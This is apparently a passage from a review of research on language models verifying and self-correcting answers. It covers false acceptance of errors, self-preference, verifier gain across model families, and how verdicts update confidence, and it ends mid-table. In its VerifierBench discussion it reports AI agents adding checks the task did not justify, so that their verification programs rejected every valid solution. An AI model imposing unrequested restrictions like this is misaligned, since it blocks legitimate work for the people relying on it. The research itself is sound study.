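*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) comes much closer to the right design. Six small models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, its own and the other five models', without being told which model wrote them. The statistical analysis adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each generator's errors are. The second adjustment matters because stronger models' errors tend to be harder to detect, as *Hard2Verify* (2025) found. The analysis also adjusts for how readily each verifier accepts answers to each question, which removes much of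 the selection effect.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of comparable errors of its own, and 8.53 means about 93%.

This is good evidence that authorship matters beyond the difficulty of the question, at least for small models judging medical images. But a verifier that accepts its own error may be reaching the same wrong conclusion again, not recognising its own writing. In a related test, the models retried 1,503 questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers. Only 8% of the new answers were right, and 76% repeated the old error or were compatible with it.

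Verifiers' general preference for their own answers also contributes. When Jin and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the verifiers favoured their own right answers as well as their own wrong ones. The preference averaged 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but no single model showed a clear difference between the two after correction for multiple tests.

The trivia experiment with Gemma is consistent with this. Kumaran and colleagues also showed the model wrong answers that it had not written and measured how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 means not at all. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers from elsewhere were plausible, and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. Plausibility makes a large difference, and a model's own wrong answer is the one it found most plausible.

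These two experiments compare verdicts. The best evidence on repairs comes from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), in which five models and a group of people revised their own and each other's answers to the same questions. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, revising their own answers changed the models' accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. Only DeepSeek-R1, by far the most accurate of the five, improved the answers of most other models, and it helped most where its lead over the model that wrote the answers was largest. This fits the calculation for GPT-4, in which a stronger model repairs a weaker one's errors mainly because it can solve more of the problems.

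But it is possible to improve one's own answers despite the selection effect. The people in the study averaged 83.0% accuracy on their first answers, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 82.9%. After revision, the people's accuracy rose to 88.0%, while Claude's fell to 81.5%. Like the models, the people had no new information, and the errors left for them to fix were on questions they had just failed.

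### Detection, location and correction on three models

Yin Li's January 2026 experiment, in which Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it flagged, tested each model only on its own errors. Each model had to judge a wrong answer, correct it, and name the wrong step. It then tried again to correct the answer, with the step it had named as a hint. In a further test, it checked and solved the problem again for up to three rounds.

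| Model | First accuracy | Errors judged incorrect | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint | Repaired in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) | 90 of 148 (61%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) | 114 of 168 (68%) |

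Yin Li calls the pattern in the fourth column an "accuracy-correction paradox" because the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. The proposed explanation, the error depth hypothesis, is that stronger models make deeper errors, such as misreading the question or using faulty logic, while weaker models make many calculation mistakes, which they can fix on a second look.

The paradox depends on very few answers. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's recovery rate is 6% to 35%, which contains the whole interval for GPT-3.5, 20% to 34%. If DeepSeek had repaired three more answers, the two rates would have been equal. With hints, DeepSeek repaired three more, and the order of the models reversed.

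The difference may still be real, but the selection effect would produce it even if the kind of error didn't matter. To find out whether DeepSeek is worse at correction than GPT-3.5, one would have to give each model the other's errors.

The results after three rounds are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they look, because the score is the best rate reached over the rounds. The two weaker models repaired over 60% of their errors and DeepSeek only 20%. But if an error counts as repaired once any round produces the right answer, three independent attempts with GPT-3.5's 27% chance of success would already repair 61%. Someone without the answer key wouldn't know which round to trust. Yin Li also didn't run the procedure on right answers, so we don't know how many right answers three rounds of checking would have spoiled.

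### Are stronger models' errors deeper?

The direct evidence for the hypothesis is a classification of the errors, which the models made themselves:

| Kind of error | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or badly set-up problem | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| Faulty logic | 33% | 25% | 13% |
| Calculation | 22% | 37% | 62% |

Claude classified its own mistakes even though it had judged 90% of these wrong answers to be correct, and a model that doesn't understand its error is a poor judge of its type. DeepSeek's percentages can't come from all 30 errors. They fit a total of 9, 18 or 27, so some errors apparently have no label.

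Even if the labels are accurate, they only partly support the hypothesis. 63% of Claude's errors were labeled deep, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's. Under the hypothesis, Claude should have repaired a smaller share of errors than GPT-3.5, but it repaired a slightly larger share.

In *MatSciBench*, 25.1% of the successful self-corrections fixed a calculation error, 24.2% a conceptual error and 15.2% a misreading. So models sometimes repair errors deeper than miscalculation. But we can't tell which kind was easiest to repair without knowing how common each kind was among all the errors.

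Tao and colleagues' study also gives little support to a simple rule about which models can fix their errors. When told that an answer was wrong, some models fixed more answers than a random reshuffle would have, and others fixed fewer.

### Why location hints helped in one study and hurt in another

Yin Li reports that hints about an error's location hurt all three models. In the table, recovery rates fell by about half for the two weaker models, Claude and GPT-3.5, but DeepSeek's rose from 5 to 8 of 30. These drops seem to contradict Tyen and colleagues, who found that knowing the location helped.

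The main difference is that Tyen and colleagues used hints with the true error locations, marked by people or a program, while Yin Li used locations that the model itself had named. Yin Li doesn't report how often those locations were right. A wrong hint can point the model to a correct step instead of the real mistake. Claude's hints are especially doubtful, since it rarely detected that its answers were wrong.

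The two studies also used the hints differently. Tyen and colleagues removed the wrong step and everything after it, so PaLM 2 continued from correct text. In Yin Li's experiment, the model still had access to its complete wrong solution. This may explain why cutting a solution at a random step repaired some answers in Tyen and colleagues' study, while a doubtful hint lowered the recovery rate in Li's. Samanta and colleagues' models also had to rely on error locations they had named themselves, and they improved when the system cut the solution back to those locations.

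Finally, "helped" and "hurt" are relative to different baselines. Tyen and colleagues compared giving the model the error's true location with giving it a random location and with leaving the answer alone, which repairs nothing. Yin Li compared giving the model a hint with asking it to check every step. With a hint, GPT-3.5 still repaired 26 of its 168 errors, which is better than not revising.

Because a true location is therefore useful, Tyen and colleagues tried to get it from a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, which they tested on each of the five puzzles after training it on the other four. It found the first mistake more often than the large PaLM 2 did on four of the five. On tracking objects, for example, it did so 37.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the large model. But when they simulated location finders of varying accuracy, recoveries clearly outweighed harm on most puzzles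 only once accuracy reached about 60% to 70%, and the small model did not reach that level on any puzzle.

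## How often evaluators accept wrong answers

When an evaluator accepts a wrong answer, the error usually stays, because nobody asks for a revision. In Tyen and colleagues' work, the small PaLM 2 model missed many of the larger model's mistakes. Size can affect how many errors are missed in two ways, since a more capable evaluator should notice more of them, but the errors themselves may be harder to notice when the generator is more capable. Two early experiments found signs of both effects.

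### Two early experiments on size

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise summaries and rewrite them. They ranked these models by how well each predicted the human-written examples, because the models' sizes weren't directly comparable. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary puts the kingdom in Minecraft.

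Revision improved the larger models' summaries but made little or no difference for the smaller models, even though each model kept its original summary whenever it scored the original higher. Without this safeguard, small models did very badly at rewriting summaries in response to critiques. Even for large models, writing eight summaries and keeping the best was about as good a use of computing time as revision.

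The larger models wrote better summaries, which were also harder to criticise. People found flaws in them less often, and even when they did, a model's critique was less likely to be helpful. Larger models were still better at criticising their own work, because the ability to write useful critiques grew faster than this difficulty. But Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this trend to hold in general, and it was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers.

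A year later, Luo and colleagues had PaLM-2 models of different sizes judge answers from models of different sizes. They sampled one right and one wrong answer per question and generator, so guessing would score about 50%. They chose convincing wrong answers, such as the one the generator gave most often. On GSM8K mathematics, larger critics were generally good at judging smaller models' answers. On code, even the largest model scored only 54% on the study's main set of answers.

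On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, models of every size judged their own answers at about chance level. On the main set of TruthfulQA answers, only the largest model beat chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematics are mostly slips, which rechecking can reveal, whereas a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it when checking. The study's scores combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so they don't show which kind of mistake the larger critics avoided.

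### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Variation in Verification* (September 2025), Yefan Zhou and colleagues measured the two kinds of mistake separately. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each model as both generator and verifier. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks, eight in mathematics, one in college-level knowledge and three in reasoning about written statements.

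Every model answered every problem 64 times. From each 64 answers, the researchers drew eight, four right and four wrong where possible. A verifier saw the problem and one answer, but not the answer key. It explained its reasoning, then called the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers scored its verdicts by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, no matter how accurate the model that wrote the answers is.

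Each problem's difficulty was measured by the average share of right answers across all 15 models. Difficulty and generator strength affected different kinds of verdict.

### Right answers to hard problems

In all three subject areas, verifiers accepted a larger share of right answers as problems became easier, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on verifier errors, quote the extremes from this experiment, in which the verifier rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

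According to the researchers, this happens because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns either of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability of this is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, got 1/5 and rejected the answer.

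To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check whether GPT-4o's explanations showed mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. Most wrongful rejections therefore remain unexplained, unless GPT-4.1-mini missed many mistakes.

Comparing answers in this way can make a verifier's balanced accuracy worse than chance, which is 50%. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. When the generator is also wrong, and the two pick independently and at random from the two wrong options, they agree half the time, so the verifier rejects only half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is (0% + 50%) / 2, or 25%. With ten options, the same reasoning gives 44%, which is much closer to chance. Verifiers fell below 50% on the hardest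 reasoning problems, some of which had three options, but not on the ten-option knowledge questions.

### Wrong answers from strong generators

Verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Nearly every verifier showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. Their acceptance of right answers varied much less with generator strength. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of right answers from any generator, and slightly more from strong ones.

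This comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer per problem from each generator. The tendency of strong models to fail on harder problems therefore doesn't explain the drop.

One example suggests an explanation. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes. The probability is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18.

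Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the one that gives an odd sum. It then added them all together and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o, as a generator, left out the case in which both people pick 2. The rest of its solution was consistent and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had found the right one when it checked Llama's.

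To test the explanation on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search the generators' wrong answers for visible errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be to remove such errors from a weak model's wrong answers and check whether verifiers then accept more of those answers.

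Other factors may add to the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family and may share some misconceptions. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because a verifier that accepts a right answer marked as wrong appears to have been fooled by the generator. Grading programs also reject right answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. To catch these errors, Zhou and colleagues rechecked rejected answers with other programs and two language models, but such checks can't reveal a faulty key.

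The same pattern appeared when the much larger Qwen3-235B was the verifier, and when Qwen2.5-72B was told to solve the problem first or to grade the solution step by step. Two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on also caught fewer errors from stronger generators, though the drop was smaller. Unlike the other verifiers, these two caught more errors as problems became easier.

### When a more capable verifier helps

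Across all problems, models that solved more were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. This pattern changes when the problems are split by difficulty.

On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability. On hard problems, solved 10% to 30% of the time, greater ability helped little. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% after some early gains, and in the other two areas it hardly rose. For example, on mathematics problems solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they were equally good verifiers. The researchers suggest that even the best models solved too few of the hard problems to check answers to them reliably.

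On easy problems, those solved 80% to 90% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily until the verifier could solve about 90% of them. Beyond that threshold, verifiers with almost the same solving ability differed widely in balanced accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy on them differed by about ten points. A verifier also has to detect subtle errors in plausible solutions, and Qwen2.5-72B's verdict on the prime numbers shows that a model can have the right answer and still miss the error.

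These results make it hard to choose a verifier by size or test scores alone. Qwen3-32B solves more of the hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B, despite having fewer than half the parameters, but it was not better at verifying answers to them.

### GPT-4o compared with a 7-billion-parameter verifier

A verifier can filter many attempts at the same problem, keeping only those it accepts. The gain from filtering is the share of right answers among the accepted attempts minus the share among all attempts. One study compared this gain for GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

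GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank on the easiest problems, where both accepted nearly all right answers, and on the hardest, where neither was reliable. It also shrank when the generator was strong, because both verifiers accepted many of its wrong answers. On tasks that involved reasoning about written statements, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

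Where Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o were nearly equal as verifiers, filtering raised accuracy by about ten points at most, and often by less. Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-4o in those cases mainly because GPT-4o wasn't helping much either, so their similar results are a weak argument for small verifiers.

Filtering helped most when the generator was weak enough to make errors the verifier could detect but still produced a fair number of right answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B's before GPT-4o filtered their answers and 2.5 points higher afterwards. Filtering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these problems from 93.8% to 95.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's 95.2% when it wrote the answers itself. GPT-4o produced 193 tokens per problem when verifying answers and 482 when writing them.

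### What a verdict of "correct" is worth

How much a verdict should change our confidence in an answer depends on both acceptance rates. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the check. The verifier accepts a × true acceptance rate of all answers and is right to do so. It also accepts (1 − a) × false acceptance rate, wrongly. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

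odds after acceptance = a / (1 − a) × true acceptance rate / false acceptance rate

The first fraction is the odds that the answer is correct before the check. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "correct" multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If the ratio is 1, the verdict carries no information. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) bases a general theory of checking on Bayes' rule.

This example uses Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rates for the weak and the strong generator. We assume that the model accepts 95% of right answers from both, and that each has written 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers.

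| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 320 | 830 |
| Odds multiplied by | 2.97 | 1.14 |
| Share right before the check | 50% | 50% |
| Share right among accepted answers | 74.8% | 53.4% |

The same verdict from the same verifier is worth much less when the generator is strong.

Rejections matter too, because a system may send rejected answers to a reviser. A verdict of "incorrect" multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − true acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate). In the table, the verifier rejects 50 right and 680 wrong answers from Llama, so nearly all of the rejected answers need correcting. But if the strong generator is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier rejects 45 of the 900 right ones and 17 of the 100 wrong ones. Almost three quarters of the rejected answers are then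 already right, so the reviser can't correct them and may make them wrong.

If verifiers made independent mistakes, each favorable verdict would multiply the odds that an answer is correct. With the ratio of 2.97, three such verdicts would raise a 50% chance to 95%. With the ratio of 1.14, it would take 22. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

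Over-acceptance also distorts experiments that use a model instead of an answer key to grade answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses this bias. The accuracy that such a judge reports is:

reported accuracy = a × true acceptance rate + (1 − a) × false acceptance rate

With the rates above, two generators that are each right half the time would appear to be 63.5% and 89% accurate. Anyone who knows both rates can solve the equation for *a*. But the strong generator's two rates differ by only 12 percentage points, so a one-point error in its reported accuracy becomes an error of about eight points in the corrected accuracy.

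### Over-acceptance in other tests

Many other verifiers lean towards acceptance. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Language models wrote the feedback, and people labelled each comment from six of these models as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. At rates of 96% and 25%, a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a comment is valid by only about 1.3. Overall agreement with the human labels would be high despite this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

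Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most critical of the 14 judges. It rejected 53.5% of invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. Combining the judges' verdicts still failed to reject most invalid comments. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of them, and a rule that let any four judges veto a comment rejected 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid ones.

Jain and colleagues then used human-labeled comments to estimate each judge's two rates and correct its bias. This reduced the largest error in a generator's estimated accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 17.6% for the worst single judge. The method assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every generator. That may be reasonable for their six generators, since 86% to 96% of each one's comments were valid. But Zhou and colleagues' results show that the assumption can fail badly when generators differ more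 in strength.

*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, tests verifiers on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, mostly proofs, and mathematically trained people graded all 1,860 steps. The benchmark reports two kinds of average of the acceptance rate for right steps and the rejection rate for wrong ones, and together these determine both rates:

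| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 43% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 62% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 64% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |

All of these verifiers accept most right steps. They differ mainly in how many wrong steps they accept, and size doesn't predict this well. The two models at the bottom have at least 70 billion parameters but no reasoning mode, and they accept about twice as many wrong steps as gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model does about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model.

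The rates for wrong steps may look worse than they should. The graders marked a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, even when the step itself was fine. A verifier that judged each step separately would accept many of these steps. The models are also more than a year old, so the table is weak evidence about the best current verifiers.

Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its score from 61.5 to 74.6 on a scale that penalises a verifier for being weak at either accepting correct answers or rejecting wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B brought no clear gain.

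Proof verifiers often accept incomplete arguments. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general after showing that it held at a single point, and the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar problem with gpt-oss-120B, which it used to check proofs. Of the 13 errors it classified, 10 were wrongly accepted solutions that left out an important step, and 3 were wrong rejections.

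Evaluators still accept some wrong answers when they have a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers verifiers that compare a response with a known answer, which should be easier than judging it without one. One such model, tested on the MATH-500 problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges accept responses with no content, such as a single colon or a phrase that only announces a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%.

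### Verifiers that reject right answers

Some verifiers tend instead to reject correct answers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met the requirements. The models, which couldn't run the code, often rejected correct programs. They made more wrong judgments when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and fix any fault. This matters for self-correction because revision prompts typically ask for both. Jin and Chen suggest that detailed prompts push models towards finding fault, as Huang and colleagues' request to "find problems" may have done.

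A strict verifier can still be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tests whether verifiers can spot faults in optimisation models, the equations and constraints that a program uses to find the best plan. DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 91.7% of 132 optimisation models with planted faults but also rejected 20.0% of 60 faithful ones. Its acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a model is faithful by about 9.6 (80 / 8.3), far more than for any verifier in the *Hard2Verify* table. The tasks are very different, though, and planted faults may be easier to see than real ones. A vote over five judgments cut wrong rejections to 11.7% and caught 93.2% of the faulty models.

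Most of DeepSeek's wrong rejections came from requiring certain quantities to be whole numbers, although the reference versions of the problems allowed fractions. Its confidence in these verdicts was as high as in its correct ones.

Programs that models write to check answers can have the same fault. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI agents write such programs from a description of the task. In all 36 configurations tested, the programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Most wrong rejections in the analysed records came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. The agents had often added checks that the task didn't justify. The agents' tests missed this because they either tried only solutions that happened to pass those checks or never confirmed that the program would accept any solution.

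## Checking answers from the same model, the same family and other families

A verifier may miss an error because the generator is strong, or because the verifier would have made the same error itself. In the second case, how closely the two models are related matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Each verifier judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. A family is a series such as Qwen3 or Llama 3, whose members differ mainly in size. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

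### Verifier gain

Suppose a system keeps asking the generator for a new answer until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues measure how much this would help with what they call verifier gain, the same difference that measured the benefit of filtering with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − generator's accuracy

Verdict accuracy alone can't show this. In the invented example below, two verifiers judge the same 1,000 answers, 800 of which are right.

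| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 792 of 800 | 680 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 140 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Share right among accepted answers | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Verifier gain | 5.0 points | 16.0 points |

The two verifiers give the correct verdict equally often, but the strict one has three times the gain. It also rejects more right answers, so the generator has to try again more often. On average, the system needs 1.41 attempts per accepted answer with the strict verifier and 1.07 with the lenient one.

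Lu and colleagues checked the measure against actual resampling, using the three smallest models from each of four families and trying all 144 pairings of generator and verifier. The generator had up to nine attempts at each problem, and if the verifier accepted none, the last attempt counted. The results followed the same pattern as the calculated gains, though they were noisy where the gains were small. None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the check doesn't cover the largest ones.

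The formula can still overstate the benefit, because it pools the answers to all problems. Suppose a generator always solves 500 of 1,000 problems and never solves the rest, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 500 right and 100 wrong answers, so the formula gives a gain of 33 points. But resampling would gain nothing, because the generator never solves the other 500 problems. Lu and colleagues assume that the generator has some chance of solving each problem, and they treat the gain as an upper limit. The calculated gain is safer to use for comparing verifiers than for predicting how much resampling will help.

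### Larger verifiers accept more errors from their own family

Larger verifiers judged answers more accurately overall and rejected fewer right ones. But the share of wrong answers they accepted did not fall steadily with size and often rose. The trend was clearer when Lu and colleagues ranked the verifiers by how well they solved the problems themselves. Better solvers accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

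Verdicts can become more accurate even as false acceptance rises. Suppose a small model solves half the problems and, as a verifier, accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 75% of its verdicts are correct. A larger model solves 90% of the problems and accepts 98% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 91% of the time, mostly because it has so many right answers to accept. But the gain in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers falls from 19 points to less than 3.

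Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. The strongest families, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek reasoning models, gained very little from self-checking, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models still gained something.

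Part of this pattern comes from the design of the comparison. When a model checks its own answers, a stronger verifier is also a stronger generator, and *Variation in Verification* found that stronger generators make errors that are harder for any verifier to catch. When the model checks answers from other families, the generators stay nearly the same however strong the verifier is. A strong generator also leaves less room for improvement. If it is right 90% of the time, no verifier can raise its accuracy by more than 10 points, whereas the average across other families includes weak generators whose accuracy can rise much further.

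The rise in false acceptance therefore doesn't prove that models favour their own answers. Jin and colleagues' experiment with medical images, which adjusted for such differences, is better evidence that they do.

The family labels are also imprecise. The DeepSeek models in the study are mostly Qwen models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, yet they count as a separate family. Some pairs labeled as unrelated are therefore closely related, which probably makes the difference between families look smaller than it is.

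### Similar answers and further training

If shared mistakes are the problem, verifiers should accept more errors from generators whose answers resemble their own, whether or not the models belong to the same family. Lu and colleagues tested this on the same 12 small models. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average similarity between two models' lists. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose answers were more similar to their own, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell clearly as similarity rose.

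Similarity may partly reflect strength, because two strong models will often both give the right answer. A second measure partly corrects for this. It takes the average log probability per token that the verifier assigns to the generator's text and subtracts that generator's average over all verifiers. This removes differences between generators but not between verifiers. The false acceptance rate still rose with this measure, with a slope of 0.46 across families and 0.24 within them. Across families, an increase of 0.1 in the measure therefore went with about 4.6 more acceptances per hundred wrong answers. The slope for the gain was −0.18 across families and close to zero within them.

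The study also compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that received post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions and reason. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also made models reject fewer of their own right answers but accept more of their own wrong ones, and it lowered the gain from self-checking. Both families, especially Qwen3, became better at checking answers from other families. Limited room for improvement also affects these gains, because a more accurate generator leaves fewer errors to filter out.

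### Which tasks benefit

Models gained little from checking their own answers on any of the nine benchmarks. Having another model check the answers helped most with logic puzzles, Sudoku and the GSM8K and AIME mathematics problems. It helped less with matrix multiplication and with tests of everyday, scientific or social knowledge.

For the puzzles, the reason is fairly clear. The Sudoku grids had 12 empty cells, and once they are filled, a verifier only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Chemistry questions have no such check, because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication can be checked by multiplying both sides by a random list of numbers and comparing the results. Lu and colleagues say it has no clear shortcut, and this one saves little work on the 4-by-4 matrices they used.

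The strong result for mathematics is harder to explain, because checking a word problem often means solving it. AIME may be a special case, since similar problems may have been in some models' training data. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, including multi-step problems and programming. This is consistent with the gains, because a verifier can improve the answers a system keeps even if it is less accurate than the generator. Suppose a generator gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and a verifier accepts 600 of those and 20 of the 200 wrong ones. The verifier's accuracy is 78%, compared with the generator's 80%, but 96.8% of the accepted answers are right.

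### Have reasoning models already done the checking?

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the generators' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "I forgot". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of the older models' outputs.

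This measure is crude, because longer outputs have more chances of a match, the "wait" could be part of a story rather than a self-check, and a match doesn't show that a check caught anything. The explanation is still plausible, because if a model has already corrected the errors it can find, the remaining errors are the ones it tends to miss.

Their other explanation is that post-training makes a model's attempts more alike, so resampling keeps producing the same answer. This could limit the improvement from actual resampling, but it can't directly explain a low calculated gain, because the formula depends only on which answers the verifier accepts and would give the same result even if every attempt were identical.

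The finding seems to conflict with an earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *Mind the Gap* had each model write 128 answers per question and score them, and compared the accuracy of the best-scored answers with that of all answers. With a suitable scoring method, the benefit of self-checking grew steadily with the computation used to pre-train the model. Very small models, such as the Qwen models with half a billion parameters, gained nothing with almost every method.

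Lu and colleagues point out that this study covered older models, and that their own older models also gained more from self-checking. Song and colleagues also tested only base models. But the conflict is smaller than it looks for another reason, which is that the two studies measure different things. The benefit that grew in *Mind the Gap* was a relative one:

relative gap = improvement in accuracy / (100% − original accuracy)

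If filtering raises a weak model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, the gain is 10 points, or 20% of the possible improvement. If it raises a strong model's from 90% to 93%, the gain is only 3 points, but 30% of the possible improvement. Song and colleagues also found no such steady growth in the absolute improvement, which is closer to verifier gain. When they paired different models, the improvement rose with the verifier's capability and fell with the generator's, which fits the later studies.

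### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

Evaluators that compare two answers often prefer the one they wrote, a tendency known as self-preference. This preference is justified when their own answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes justified from unjustified self-preference. In the study, 11 models compared their own answers with those of seven others on questions with known answers. The models saw each pair in both orders, without names. The informative pairs are those in which exactly one answer is right.

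The results below are for 500 competition mathematics problems. The third column covers cases where the evaluator preferred its own answer, and the last two cover cases where its answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

| Evaluator | Picked the right answer | Own answer was right when preferred | Preferred own wrong answer, average of seven opponents | Preferred own wrong answer over GPT-4o's |
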